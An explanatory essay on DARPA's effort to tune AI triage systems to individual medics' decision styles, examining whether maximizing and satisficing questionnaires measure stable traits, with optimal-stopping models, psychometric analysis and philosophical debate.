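# Tuning an AI to One Person's Decision Style: Are the Trait Measures Good Enough?

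## What it means to tune an AI to one person's decision style

Tuning an AI to a person's decision style means measuring how that person habitually decides and setting the AI to decide the same way. A decision style is supposed to be a habit, distinct from skill or knowledge. For example, some people accept risks that others avoid, and some search for the best option while others take the first acceptable one. The idea matters most where competent people disagree. A US military research program has applied it to battlefield triage, the choice of whom to treat first when a medic cannot treat everyone at once.

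Suppose two combat medics, Hale and Ortiz, have the same training and reach the same two casualties. One casualty is near death, while the other has lesser wounds and will probably live if treatment starts soon. Hale treats the casualty with the better odds, Ortiz treats the one who is worse hurt, and neither has made a medical error. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) gave medical staff a series of such cases and took a preference for the more survivable casualty as a sign that a medic puts weight on saving as many lives as possible. An untuned AI decides the same way for everyone, so it can agree with Hale or Ortiz but not both. An AI tuned to Ortiz and deciding in Ortiz's place would treat the worse-hurt casualty.

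In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) showed such a switch on a small language model. In their scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief has the worse injuries. With no setting, the model treated the thief first because of those injuries. When instructed to give great weight to moral desert (what patients deserve for their conduct), the same model treated the other person first because of their greater "moral merit". So a setting can change an AI's choice, but it is harder to establish whether the setting describes any actual medic.

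### Why DARPA wants AI matched to individuals

Both teams come from companies in the In the Moment program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. When DARPA (2023) chose the participants, it assigned Cohn's company, Soar Technology, to measure how people decide, and Ravichandran's company, Kitware, to build AI to match.

DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the program's founding announcement, defines a difficult decision as one where trusted decision-makers frequently disagree and no right answer exists, with uncertainty, time pressure, scarce resources and conflicting values adding to the difficulty. Developers normally test an AI by comparing its answers with an answer key, such as a set of photographs with agreed labels. That method doesn't work for these decisions because there is no agreed answer to compare against.

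DARPA instead judges an AI by how closely it resembles people whom others already trust. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that the idea came from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in different places, so a program does well enough if its line falls within the range of theirs.

That comparison only matches an AI to a group of experts. An AI in the middle of the spread would pass and still decide differently from Ortiz. The case for matching one individual rests on responsibility. DARPA's example is the senior surgeon who commands a combat hospital and would probably be held responsible for every decision made there, including a machine's. DARPA argues in its announcement that such a commander will let an AI decide without supervision only if it is highly aligned with that commander in particular. Matt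 Turek, then the program's manager, added that values fixed in advance for everyone would not suit combat, where a commander's intent changes between situations. *From Talk to Triage*, a later paper by researchers from the program, widens the argument by rejecting a single universal set of values for AI and proposing systems that people can adjust to the domain, the task and the user.

DARPA uses "trust" narrowly, to mean the willingness to hand over a difficult decision. *In the Moment*, DARPA's current description, gives the research question as whether alignment to individual humans affects that willingness in high-stakes domains. (It uses "super intelligence" where earlier documents used "AI"; an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to make that change, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.) British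 and American scientists studied the same question with UK military medics in October 2025, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl.

In the program's terms, a probe is a scenario question, such as the choice between the two casualties, whose answer helps to estimate something about the person. The alignment target is the description of a person that developers set the AI to match. The alignment score measures how closely the AI's decisions match the person's, typically from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match.

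Tuning an AI this way assumes that experts disagree because they have different ways of deciding. In Drexel News' *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm*, Viktoria Greanya, chief scientist at another participating company, called it an "assumption" that everybody decides differently. Disagreement is easy to find. *Teaching Military Medical Ethics* (2010) describes an unpublished pilot survey by Daniel Dakar, who asked 19 Israeli combat medics about an incident with several lightly to moderately wounded Israeli soldiers and one severely wounded Palestinian. Ten would treat the soldiers first and one would treat the Palestinian first. The other eight would first check that no comrade's life was in danger, but they disagreed about the order of treatment after that. This case may have a right answer, however. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons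 to set the order of treatment, so some of the answers look more like departures from a rule than differences in style.

Other disagreements may have more ordinary causes. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, raters applied one triage tool to thirty written cases, and nine of the cases received ratings at all four levels of urgency. Agreement was 0.60 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose only to 0.62 when the researchers excluded upgrades that raters had made at their own discretion. The remaining disagreement was over how to apply the tool's own criteria, which suggests error or an unclear tool. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Application Provides Accurate Medical Triage Advice*, six emergency physicians judged 26 cases chosen because earlier raters had disagreed about them. They were unanimous on nine, then worked out a joint answer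 for all 26. If an hour of discussion can settle a disagreement, a lasting personal trait is not the obvious explanation, though the more hesitant physicians may have given way.

### What counts as an attribute

DARPA calls the characteristics it wants to measure "key decision-maker attributes." The 2022 announcement says these indicate which outcomes a person prefers, how the person decides, or both. Its two examples are seeking risk versus avoiding it, and maximizing (seeking the best option) versus satisficing (taking the first option that meets one's standard).

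Three years later the agency was still asking what the attributes are. In August 2025 it published a call for small businesses to study "predictive psychological architectures" for decision-making. The call, DARPA's *SBIR*, again names maximizing versus satisficing as an example. One task is to validate "the scientific hypothesis" that one can meaningfully link people's decisions to such attributes, and that the attributes are "identifiable and measurable". DARPA's accompanying *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* says that there is no canonical set of attributes and that the research is supposed to find attributes that generalize and predict trust. "We need to understand what to align to," the agency wrote. CoVar (2026), a machine-learning company, announced its contract under the call in April 2026.

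Some of the program's own researchers assume what the funder lists as a hypothesis. Cohn and colleagues describe the attributes as "stable, psychologically grounded traits" and base their measurements on that assumption.

The scope of the concept has also changed. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, listed risk tolerance and rule following alongside subject-matter expertise and human values. The 2025 answers to applicants define an attribute as something that shapes an expert's decision outside of competence, which excludes expertise but still includes values. Decision style is narrower than DARPA's term because it excludes values too. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote triage scenarios for six attributes that include both styles and values. They define risk aversion as a preference for actions whose outcomes vary less,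 even if the expected result is somewhat worse. Protocol focus means sticking to the rules even when that seems wasteful. Both describe how a person decides. Fairness and moral desert are values because they concern what a patient's identity or conduct should count for.

One choice is rarely enough to tell which of these explains it. Hale treated the casualty who had the better odds. Perhaps Hale wants to save as many lives as possible, which is a value. Hale may instead dislike gambling and prefer the surer result, which is a style. Or Hale may never have learned the procedure that the dying casualty needs, which is a gap in competence that no one would want an AI to copy. Hale may also have lost a critical patient an hour ago and would choose differently tomorrow, in which case the choice expresses a momentary preference. To separate these explanations, researchers need many choices from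 the same person, made on different days and in cases designed so that value, style and skill would lead to different actions.

### Reading the numbers

Psychologists cannot observe risk aversion or maximizing directly, so they infer such characteristics, which they call constructs, from people's answers or behavior. They usually use a questionnaire scale, which is a set of statements, such as "I keep looking until I have found the best option", that people rate from, say, 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A person's score is the average of their ratings.

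The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. If five people score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, their average is 4. The squared distances from that average are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, and the average of those squares, 2, is the variance. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 1.4, so a person who scores 5.4 is about one standard deviation above the average.

A correlation, written *r*, says how closely two measures go together across people. Restate each person's two scores as distances from the average in standard deviations, multiply them, and average the products over everyone:

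*r* = average of (*z*₁ × *z*₂)

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the two restated scores. The result, *r*, lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. For someone one standard deviation above average on the first measure, the best straight-line prediction on the second is *r* standard deviations above average.

The square of a correlation, *r*, is the share of variance explained, meaning how much of the variation in one measure is associated with the other, whether or not one causes the other. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report a correlation of 0.22 between how well an AI's decisions matched those of a military medic and how much the medic trusted it, which means about 5 percent of the variance is explained. The table puts a few correlations in more concrete terms, and its last column assumes that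 both measures follow bell curves.

| Correlation | Share of variance explained | Cut in the typical error of a prediction | Chance that, of two people, the higher scorer on one measure is also higher on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 0.5% | 53% |
| 0.22 | 5% | 2% | 57% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 13% | 67% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 40% | 80% |

A correlation of 0.22 can matter a good deal to an organization that makes thousands of decisions, because small advantages add up. But tuning is about one particular person, and for one person a prediction based on that correlation is only a little better than a coin toss.

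### The argument for tuning

DARPA's reasoning, spelled out and applied to any single attribute, needs six premises.

1. The attribute is one thing, and not several characteristics under a shared name.
2. Researchers can measure it repeatably, so that the same person gets about the same score next month.
3. The score predicts what the person chooses.
4. The attribute carries over to new situations, including ones unlike those in which researchers measured it.
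5. Developers can set an AI to it.
6. An AI with that setting serves the person better than an untuned AI would.

The first four concern people, and a problem with any of them affects the ones that follow. If two questionnaires for the same attribute rank people differently, Ortiz's AI will behave according to whichever one Ortiz happened to fill in. If Ortiz's score changes from month to month, the AI will be tuned to a score that no longer describes Ortiz.

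The claim that attributes carry over is easy to protect from evidence. Cohn and colleagues allow that a medic who puts great weight on saving many lives may turn to the most critical patients once enough others are safe. They count this as the same attribute at work under new conditions. They may well be right, but unless researchers state beforehand which conditions should cause the switch, no change in behavior could count against the claim.

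Setting an AI to an attribute is an engineering problem, largely separate from measuring that attribute in a person. A language model can follow an instruction to be highly risk-averse whether or not the score used to write the instruction accurately describes anyone.

The last premise is a comparison, and it doesn't automatically follow from the other five. Even a rough score might help if people differ a great deal, but if they differ little, an AI set to the population average is already close to everyone and tuning adds little. The comparison also depends on what it means to serve someone. DARPA measures willingness to delegate, but a commander may gladly delegate to an AI that repeats the commander's own mistakes. A stricter standard is whether the AI's choices come closer to those the person would have made, or would endorse after reflection. Neither standard accounts for the casualties,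 who also have a stake in whose habits the AI copies.

The tests follow in the order of the list, with maximizing as the main example and risk preference and moral choice for comparison.

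## Maximizing and satisficing: a goal and a way of searching

Maximizing and satisficing were originally part of a theory of how everyone makes decisions. Almost fifty years later, psychologists began using the terms to describe differences between people. In doing so, they combined a goal with a way of searching, though a person can have one without the other.

### From everyone to some people

Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that people know their options, can rank every outcome and can calculate which option leads to the best one. The social scientist Herbert Simon thought this was more than anyone could do. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wrote that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people make such calculations when a choice is at all complex. In the middle of a chess game, for example, he estimated that the next eight moves by each player can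 unfold in about 10²⁴ legal ways. A player who will settle for any clearly winning position has far less to examine. In two positions that Simon tried, fewer than 100 lines of play were enough.

Simon proposed that people sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examine options one at a time and take the first satisfactory one. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers it. The standard rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. In a second paper, in 1956, Simon called this satisficing and concluded that living things satisfice and generally do not optimize.

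People satisfice partly because of their own limits. Simon observed that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin" of the chooser, because a limited ability to calculate restricts a choice just as a shortage of buyers does. A machine that chooses for a person has different limits.

Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, asked whether some people are maximizers and others satisficers. They wrote a questionnaire and gave it to 1,747 people, including students, nurses and travelers at a train station. People who scored high on maximizing tended to report more regret and less happiness. The paper's claim that some people want the best option and others don't is compatible with Simon's claim that people cannot find it.

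Simon already hinted at such differences in the 1955 paper, suggesting that when nothing satisfactory turns up, one chooser may lower the standard while a more persistent one looks for more options. But he treated both as ways of adjusting to circumstances and did not propose to score anyone on them.

"No one maximizes in all domains," Schwartz and colleagues wrote, and they doubted that anyone looks for the prettiest stamp to put on a tax return. They suggested that high scorers may maximize in more areas of life than other people do, without having higher standards in general. If so, an AI could not tell from a score alone whether a given decision falls in one of those areas.

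### Wanting the best and searching for it

By 2016 psychologists had published eleven measures of maximizing, with conflicting definitions. Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, tried to settle the definition. In their model, a maximizer has the goal of choosing the best option and pursues it with a strategy of seeking out alternatives and comparing them. Someone who has only the goal or only the strategy is not a maximizer.

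Wanting the best option is different from having high standards. Cheek and Schwartz imagine a satisficer who will sell a house for $500,000 or more, and a maximizer who wants the highest offer, whatever it is. If the best offer is $475,000, the maximizer sells and the satisficer takes the house off the market, because the satisficer has the higher standard. The maximizer differs in being willing to keep looking after finding something acceptable.

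A person can also have the goal without the strategy. Cheek and Schwartz describe a shopper who wants the best product and buys the one a consumer magazine rates highest. By their definition this shopper isn't a maximizer, because someone else did the comparing. The same is true of anyone who asks an AI to find the best option. Such a person might score low on searching, and an AI tuned to that score would search little even though the person asked for the best.

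Cheek and Schwartz leave regret and difficulty in deciding out of their definition of maximizing. Fear of regret may cause people to maximize, and regret may follow when they do, but neither is part of maximizing. Someone who wants the best can choose easily when one of three options is better in every respect, but may struggle with thousands of options, depending partly on ability and time. Including difficulty in the definition would also make it impossible to ask whether maximizing causes it. A more practical reason to leave it out when tuning an AI is that the AI doesn't need to reproduce a person's difficulty in order to choose for them.

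The two-component model is a proposed definition of "maximizing." Cheek and Schwartz base it on Simon's theory and the ordinary meaning of "maximize," not on new data, and they acknowledge that it may not fit every culture. Other psychologists leave the search, or even the goal, out of their definitions. Under any of these definitions, a single score that combines the goal and the search fits poorly with DARPA's first premise, that an attribute is one thing, if the goal can stay the same while the search changes. A simple mathematical model of search shows how that happens.

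### When to stop looking

Suppose Hale, one of the two medics from the triage example, is looking for an apartment. Each apartment has a value to Hale between 0 and 1, every value in that range is equally likely, and Hale can learn it only by viewing the apartment. The time and trouble of each viewing amount to a loss of *c* on the same scale. Hale wants the highest value after subtracting *c* for every viewing.

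Call the best apartment so far *z*. The next one improves on it with probability 1 − *z*. If it does, its value lies on average halfway between *z* and 1, so the average improvement is (1 − *z*)/2. The expected gain from one more viewing is therefore

(1 − *z*) × (1 − *z*)/2 = (1 − *z*)²/2

Another viewing is worth it as long as this gain exceeds *c*. The two are equal when (1 − *z*)² = 2*c*, which puts the stopping point at

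*z*\* = 1 − √(2*c*)

Hale should take the first apartment at or above that value. It is enough to think one viewing ahead, because the best apartment so far can only improve. Once another viewing isn't worth its cost, no later one will be. Demers (2018), in *The Duration of Optimal Stopping Problems*, gives the same threshold for a seller who cannot go back to an offer after refusing it. (The rule applies when *c* is at most 0.5. Above that, even the first look costs more than it brings on average.)

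An apartment reaches the threshold with probability √(2*c*), so Hale should expect 1/√(2*c*) viewings. If each one costs 0.02, the threshold is 0.80 and Hale expects to see 5 apartments. If viewings become a hundred times cheaper, at 0.0002, the threshold rises to 0.98 and the expected number to 50. An observer would probably call Hale a satisficer in the first case and a maximizer in the second, yet Hale's goal hasn't changed at all. (By Cheek and Schwartz's strict definition neither search is maximizing, since a person set on the very best would have to see every apartment.)

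Raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering the cost of a viewing. If the values run from 0 to 100 and a viewing still costs 0.02, Hale again holds out for the top 2 percent and expects about 50 viewings. This is one way to explain why nobody searches for the prettiest stamp without assuming that people choose stamps and homes in different styles.

Chance alone also makes the same person search longer on some occasions than on others. With the threshold at 0.80, one search in five ends at the first apartment, and about one in nine continues past the tenth. A researcher who counted Hale's viewings in a single search would learn little about Hale's threshold and even less about the goal behind it.

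Even an accurate estimate of a person's threshold leaves their goal uncertain, because the threshold also depends on what they believe about the options. In the general form of the rule, given in *BEACON* (2025), the threshold depends on the spread of values as well as the search cost, and is higher where exceptionally good options are more common. So two people with the same goal and the same costs will stop at different points if only one of them expects a rare bargain. In the model in *Sequential Search with Planning* (2026), the stopping point also depends on the costs of planning how far to search and of changing the plan.

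Simon would have objected to the model on more basic grounds. In the appendix to his 1955 paper, he works out the best acceptance price for a house, then points out that to use it, the seller would need almost complete information about future offers. People generally don't have that information, or even know what searching costs them. He suggested that a real seller starts with a high price and adjusts it after watching the offers. Hale's threshold of 0.80 may likewise be a rough habit from earlier searches, which makes it even less safe to infer from it what Hale values.

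One way to learn more is to watch the same person search at several levels of difficulty. A person who weighs the difficulty will search longer when searching gets easier, while a person with a fixed standard will stop at the same point. Schwartz and colleagues describe related work by Wieczorkowska and Burnstein, who distinguished people with a narrow range of acceptable options from people with a broad one. A well-adapted chooser switches between the two, using a broad range when searching is hard and a narrow one when it is easy. On that view, it is useful to record how Hale's stopping point changes with the difficulty of searching, which a single position on a scale from satisficer to maximizer leaves out.

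### Whether an AI should copy the habit

Suppose an AI does the searching and can assess each apartment at a total cost of 0.0002, compared with 0.02 for Hale. Developers could give the AI Hale's stopping point, or give it Hale's goal and let it work out its own stopping point. The table compares these two settings with Hale searching alone, using either Hale's own stopping point or the AI's.

| Who searches | Cost per look | Stopping point | Expected looks | Average value found | Value after costs |
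|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hale, by the best rule | 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| AI with Hale's habit | 0.0002 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.899 |
| AI with Hale's goal | 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Hale with the AI's stopping point | 0.02 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

The AI with Hale's habit does better than Hale, but only because looking at apartments takes it little effort. It does about 0.08 worse than an AI with Hale's goal because it stops searching early to save effort it no longer needs to save. In the last row, the same mistake leads to too much searching, and Hale would do better to take the first apartment.

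Simon's theory supports the same conclusion. Simon wrote that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize", which makes satisficing a way of coping with a limit. The later essay *From substantive to procedural rationality* defines behavior as substantively rational when it suits a person's goals under the given conditions, so the person contributes only the goals and the environment determines the rest. When search takes little effort, those conditions change. An AI that serves Hale's goal should then behave differently from Hale, which would lower its alignment score if the score compares their stopping points.

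Researchers who try to infer people's preferences from their behavior have run into a similar problem. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) tested the simple assumption that people value most what they choose most against how people judge others' preferences, and found little support for it. More realistic models of human decision-making did better. People appear to allow for other people's mistakes readily. In the experiments in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), observers guessing someone's goal considered that the person might have planned badly or slipped up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that inferring values accurately requires richer models of human limits. It also warns that preferences alone don't capture everything that motivates people, which applies to Hale's single number for an apartment too.

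There may also be reasons to copy a person's limits. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which mainly discusses AI in video games, suggests that designers can make an AI more human-like by restricting how far ahead it plans or how much it remembers, and that human biases make its behavior more relatable. That is a good reason in a game, where players want human-like behavior, but in an apartment search Hale mostly wants to find an apartment. In DARPA's setting, predictability is a better reason to copy a habit. A commander who answers for a machine's decisions may prefer one that stops searching where the commander would have, even if the results are somewhat worse. But this is a preference about the machine, and developers can ask the commander about it directly.

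### Costs that remain when an AI searches

The argument for copying the goal depends on the AI removing nearly all of the search cost, which it often won't do. Suppose a quarter of Hale's 0.02 cost per look comes from waiting for a home, and the AI removes everything except the wait. The cost per look is then 0.005, the best stopping point is 0.90, and the AI should expect to look at 10 apartments, twice as many as Hale would see and a fifth of the 50 that a nearly free search would justify.

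The AI's own behavior can bring back other drawbacks of searching. It takes up Hale's attention if it sends fifty apartments to compare, and reduces Hale's privacy if it gives fifty landlords Hale's income and employment details. Searching also uses computation, and *BEACON* applies the stopping rule to this, to decide when a language model should stop generating candidate answers to a question. So an AI with Hale's goal still needs information about which drawbacks Hale cares about. The point where Hale used to stop searching is some evidence of how much they matter in total, but it doesn't show how much each one matters.

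In triage, much of the harm from a longer search falls on the casualty rather than the medic. Suppose Ortiz, the other medic, radios hospitals one after another to find the best place for a casualty, and accepts the third because the casualty is bleeding. An AI that could query every hospital at once would remove most of that delay, so it should compare them all. If the delay came from examining the casualty instead, a faster computer would save little time, and the AI should stop about as early as Ortiz did. Ortiz's early stopping would look the same in both cases, and it need not reflect a taste for "good enough" in either.

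### Being content with enough

Some people, perhaps including Hale, may be content with a decent apartment and not care whether a better one exists. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that maximizers may get objectively better results and still feel worse about them, which is a reason to respect this preference. An AI that kept reporting better apartments could spoil Hale's satisfaction with a good one. Experiments could test whether the same would happen if the AI searched silently and returned only its final choice.

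The philosopher Michael Slote went further and defended satisficing even when it saves nothing. *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984) and *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) argue that a person can reasonably turn down something better because what they have is enough. In one example, someone who has had a good lunch declines a snack from a nearby refrigerator. The snack would be enjoyable and free, but the person feels no need for it. If Slote is right, easy search doesn't make Hale's standard obsolete, because saving effort was never its purpose.

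Philip Pettit, replying to Slote in the same 1984 symposium, objected that someone who judges one option better, and can have it without giving up anything more, has no reason to take the worse one. A critic can also look for a hidden benefit in the refusal, such as a better appetite at dinner, which would make refusing the best option overall. Slote's defenders can answer that this makes it true by definition that people maximize, since a critic can always invent a benefit to explain a refusal.

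For an AI that works for Hale, much of this dispute makes no difference. Slote treats contentment as a legitimate place to stop, and a critic can treat it as one more thing Hale values, but either view gives the AI a reason not to keep searching. Slote and Pettit disagree when the AI has found two acceptable apartments and one is better in every way that matters to Hale. Pettit would require the AI to choose the better one, while Slote would allow either. Pettit seems to have the stronger case when an agent is acting on someone else's behalf. Hale may decline a benefit because Hale has enough, but an assistant that declines it for Hale needs some sign that Hale would want that.

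The difficulty is greater when other people bear the result. Slote also describes a hotel manager who gives a stranded family a free cabin, choosing the first suitable one on the list without looking for the best. The manager seems to have done nothing wrong. Ben Bradley objected in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) that satisficing moral theories can permit a person to prevent a better outcome for no reason, as long as the result is still good enough. A casualty would find that hard to accept, because a medic's contentment with an adequate outcome doesn't justify giving the casualty less than the AI could have found just as easily.

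Uncertainty gives people a separate reason to satisfice. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso proposed in 2011 that when nobody can put meaningful probabilities on the outcomes, people should choose the option that stays good enough under the widest range of conditions. This reason still applies when searching takes little effort, because looking at more options doesn't supply the missing probabilities. The rule is a way to compare options and doesn't set how many to look at, so an AI could follow it and still search widely for the option that satisfies it best.

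Hale's past searches fit all of these explanations. A direct question would help separate some of them: if an AI could check fifty more apartments without taking your time or attention or reducing your privacy, would you want it to? Someone who stopped early to save effort should say yes. If someone says no because they are content with enough, their stopping point belongs in the alignment target.

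## What the maximizing questionnaires measure

Psychologists usually measure maximizing with questionnaires rather than by asking people directly whether they would want fifty more options checked. The questionnaires define maximizing differently, so the same person can score as a maximizer on one and a satisficer on another.

### What each scale counts

The original questionnaire, the Maximization Scale by Schwartz and colleagues, has 13 statements. Some are about having high standards ("I never settle for second best"), some are about looking for alternatives, such as trying other radio stations when the current one is fine, and some are about finding decisions hard ("I often find it difficult to shop for a gift for a friend"). Schwartz and colleagues combined all the answers into one score.

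In *A short form of the Maximization Scale*, Nenkov, Morrin and colleagues (2008) divided the statements into three parts, which they named high standards, alternative search and decision difficulty. They kept two statements for each part and advised researchers to look at the separate scores as well as the total.

*Are maximizers really unhappy?* (Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse, 2008) argued instead that maximizing is a single general tendency to pursue the best option, and that having trouble writing letters, for example, has little to do with it. Its Maximizing Tendency Scale keeps three of the original statements and adds six, including "I am a maximizer" and "I never settle." *An item response theory and factor analytic examination* (Weinhardt, Morse and colleagues, 2012) later cut these nine statements to six, and *Understanding the Construct of Maximizing Tendency* (Dalal, Diab and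 colleagues, 2015) cut them to seven. Both removed the statements about considering alternatives.

In *Maximizing without difficulty*, Lai (2010) gave the original scale to business students in Norway. Hardly any scored as maximizers, yet many said they were. They explained that many of the situations in the statements were irrelevant to them or too trivial to maximize over. Lai tried out 30 statements and kept five that mention no particular situation. These five cover search and standards but not difficulty.

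*The Maximization Inventory* (Turner, Rim and colleagues, 2012) left out standards and kept difficulty. It added a separate scale for satisficing, which earlier researchers had treated as a low score on maximizing. The Decision Making Tendency Inventory (Misuraca and colleagues, 2015) has two scales each for maximizing, satisficing and "minimizing", or aiming for the least that will do. Cheek and Schwartz point out that that inventory's "resolute" maximizing scale mostly measures high standards, and its "fearful" maximizing scale mostly measures difficulty.

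| Scale | Statements | Standards | Search | Difficulty | Satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximization Scale | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low score |
| Short form by Nenkov and colleagues | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low score |
| Maximizing Tendency Scale | 9 | Mostly | A little | No | Low score |
| Its two revisions | 6 or 7 | Yes | No | No | Low score |
| Lai's scale | 5 | Yes | Yes | No | Low score |
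| Maximization Inventory | 34 | No | Yes | Yes | Separate scale |
| Decision Making Tendency Inventory | 29 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two separate scales |

Researchers also disagree about what individual statements measure. One statement describes imagining "what all the other possibilities are" before choosing. Nenkov and colleagues treat it as a measure of high standards, while Lai treats it as a measure of search. A 2014 scale by Richardson and colleagues uses it to measure decision difficulty, and the Decision Making Tendency Inventory uses it to measure fearful maximizing.

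### Which answers go together

Factor analysis uses the correlations between answers to estimate how many characteristics a questionnaire measures. Suppose people who agree with one statement about search tend to agree with the other search statements, but are no more likely than anyone else to agree with the statements about standards. The analysis then needs at least two underlying characteristics, called factors, to account for the answers. A statement's loading on a factor, usually between 0 and 1, shows how closely answers to the statement follow that factor. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in those answers that the factor accounts for. Researchers have to name each factor themselves, by deciding what the statements with high loadings on it have in common.

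Nenkov and colleagues analyzed ten sets of answers to the original scale, from 5,200 people in all. Six of the 13 statements had average loadings below 0.50. The statement about fantasizing about a different life had a loading of 0.29, so the factor accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in answers to it.

Rim, Turner and colleagues (2011), in *Studies of the dimensionality, correlates, and meaning of measures*, found the same three factors among students at Ohio State University, but the factors were only weakly correlated. Search and difficulty correlated at 0.32, search and standards at 0.17, and difficulty and standards at 0.06. Rim and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't add the three into one score.

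The Maximizing Tendency Scale was supposed to avoid this problem by measuring one thing. But Rim and colleagues could not fit a single factor to it. Their index of misfit was 0.12, above the usual limit of about 0.08. Weinhardt and colleagues got 0.076 in another student sample and accepted a single factor "with some reservation". The fit improved after they removed three of the scale's statements.

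Rim and colleagues also reported a correlation of 0.90 between the Maximizing Tendency Scale and the high-standards part of the original, and took this to mean that the newer scale measures standards. The wording of the statements supports this interpretation, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because each student's answers to the same three statements count toward both scores. Even if all nine answers on the newer scale were uncorrelated, this overlap would produce a correlation of √(3/9), or about 0.58.

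Total scores on the original scale correlated with scores on the Maximizing Tendency Scale at about 0.50 in the studies by Diab and colleagues and Rim and colleagues, and at 0.31 in the study by Weinhardt and colleagues. So if you pick two people at random, both scales will give the higher score to the same person about 60 to 67 percent of the time. With two unrelated scales, this would happen half the time.

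### Two AIs for the same medic

Suppose Ortiz, one of the two medics from the triage example, has high standards, searches little and decides easily. On a scale from 1 to 7, Ortiz answers 6 to every statement about standards or wanting the best, and 2 to everything else. Hale has modest standards, searches widely and agonizes over decisions, so Hale answers 2 to the statements about standards or wanting the best, and 6 to everything else.

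The seven-statement version of the Maximizing Tendency Scale has six statements about standards or wanting the best, and Ortiz answers 6 to each. Ortiz answers 2 to the seventh, "I will wait for the best option, no matter how long it takes", so Ortiz's average is (6 × 6 + 2)/7, or 5.4. The original Maximization Scale has only two statements about standards, which Ortiz also answers with 6, and eleven about other things, which Ortiz answers with 2. Ortiz's average on that scale is (2 × 6 + 11 × 2)/13, or 2.6.

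| | Seven-statement Maximizing Tendency Scale | Original Maximization Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ortiz | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Hale | 2.6 | 5.4 |

Suppose developers use these scores to configure an AI that finds a hospital for each casualty. If they take Ortiz's 5.4 to mean "maximizer", the AI compares every hospital in range. If they take the 2.6 to mean "satisficer", it accepts the first adequate one. Ortiz would instead turn down hospitals that are only adequate and accept the first excellent one.

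Neither medic is unusual. If scores follow bell curves, the correlations Rim and colleagues found imply that about 13 percent of people are above average in standards and below average in both search and difficulty. About as many have the opposite pattern.

### How well each statement works

Factor analysis shows which statements belong together, while item response theory shows how much each one reveals about a person. It assumes that everyone has a position on the characteristic, written *θ* and measured in standard deviations from the average. In the version that both Rim's and Weinhardt's teams used, the chance that someone gives a certain answer or a higher one, such as "agree" or "strongly agree", is

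*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here exp is the exponential function and *b* is the position at which the chance is one half. The discrimination, *a*, describes how steeply the chance rises around that position. In the Maximizing Tendency Scale, Weinhardt and colleagues estimated a discrimination of 1.92 for "I never settle for second best", so the chance rises from 13 to 87 percent between one standard deviation below *b* and one above it. For "I am uncomfortable making decisions before I know all of my options", the discrimination was 0.59 and the chance rises only from 36 to 64 percent, so an answer to this statement is much weaker evidence of a person's position on the trait.

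Only three of the 19 different statements in the two scales reached the discrimination of 2.0 that Rim and colleagues wanted for such short scales. They also found that the scores for search and standards, and the Maximizing Tendency Scale, carry little information about people more than one standard deviation above average. About one person in six is that far above average, and this group includes the people for whom tuning would change the AI's behavior most.

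However, how well a statement discriminates depends on the other statements in the scale. Wanting to know all the options might be a good sign of wide search, even though it is a poor sign of high standards. Weinhardt and colleagues made the scale more consistent by removing this statement and two others, but it then measured something narrower.

Their analysis even gave opposite results for two statements, depending on the scale. "I never settle for second best" did well in the Maximizing Tendency Scale but badly in the original scale, where its discrimination was 0.78. The statement about imagining other possibilities did well in the original scale (2.18) but badly in the Maximizing Tendency Scale (0.75). Mixed-up item numbers may explain this, because Rim and colleagues found that the first statement did well in both scales and the second did badly in both.

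### Whether satisficing is the opposite of maximizing

Turner and colleagues concluded that satisficing is a separate characteristic from maximizing. If the two were opposites, people who score high on one should score low on the other. But satisficing had a correlation of 0.28 with search and 0.08 with difficulty, so if anything, satisficers reported searching slightly more.

That conclusion holds only if the ten statements describe satisficing, which is doubtful. A determined maximizer could easily agree with some of them, such as "All decisions have pros and cons" and "I accept that life often has uncertainty". None describes stopping at the first acceptable option. Cheek and Schwartz think some of the statements measure tolerance of uncertainty, or a habit of making the best of things.

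Some of the statements are also too easy to agree with. One of them is "At some point you need to make a decision about things." Turner and colleagues estimate that even someone two standard deviations below average on the satisficing scale is as likely as not to agree with it.

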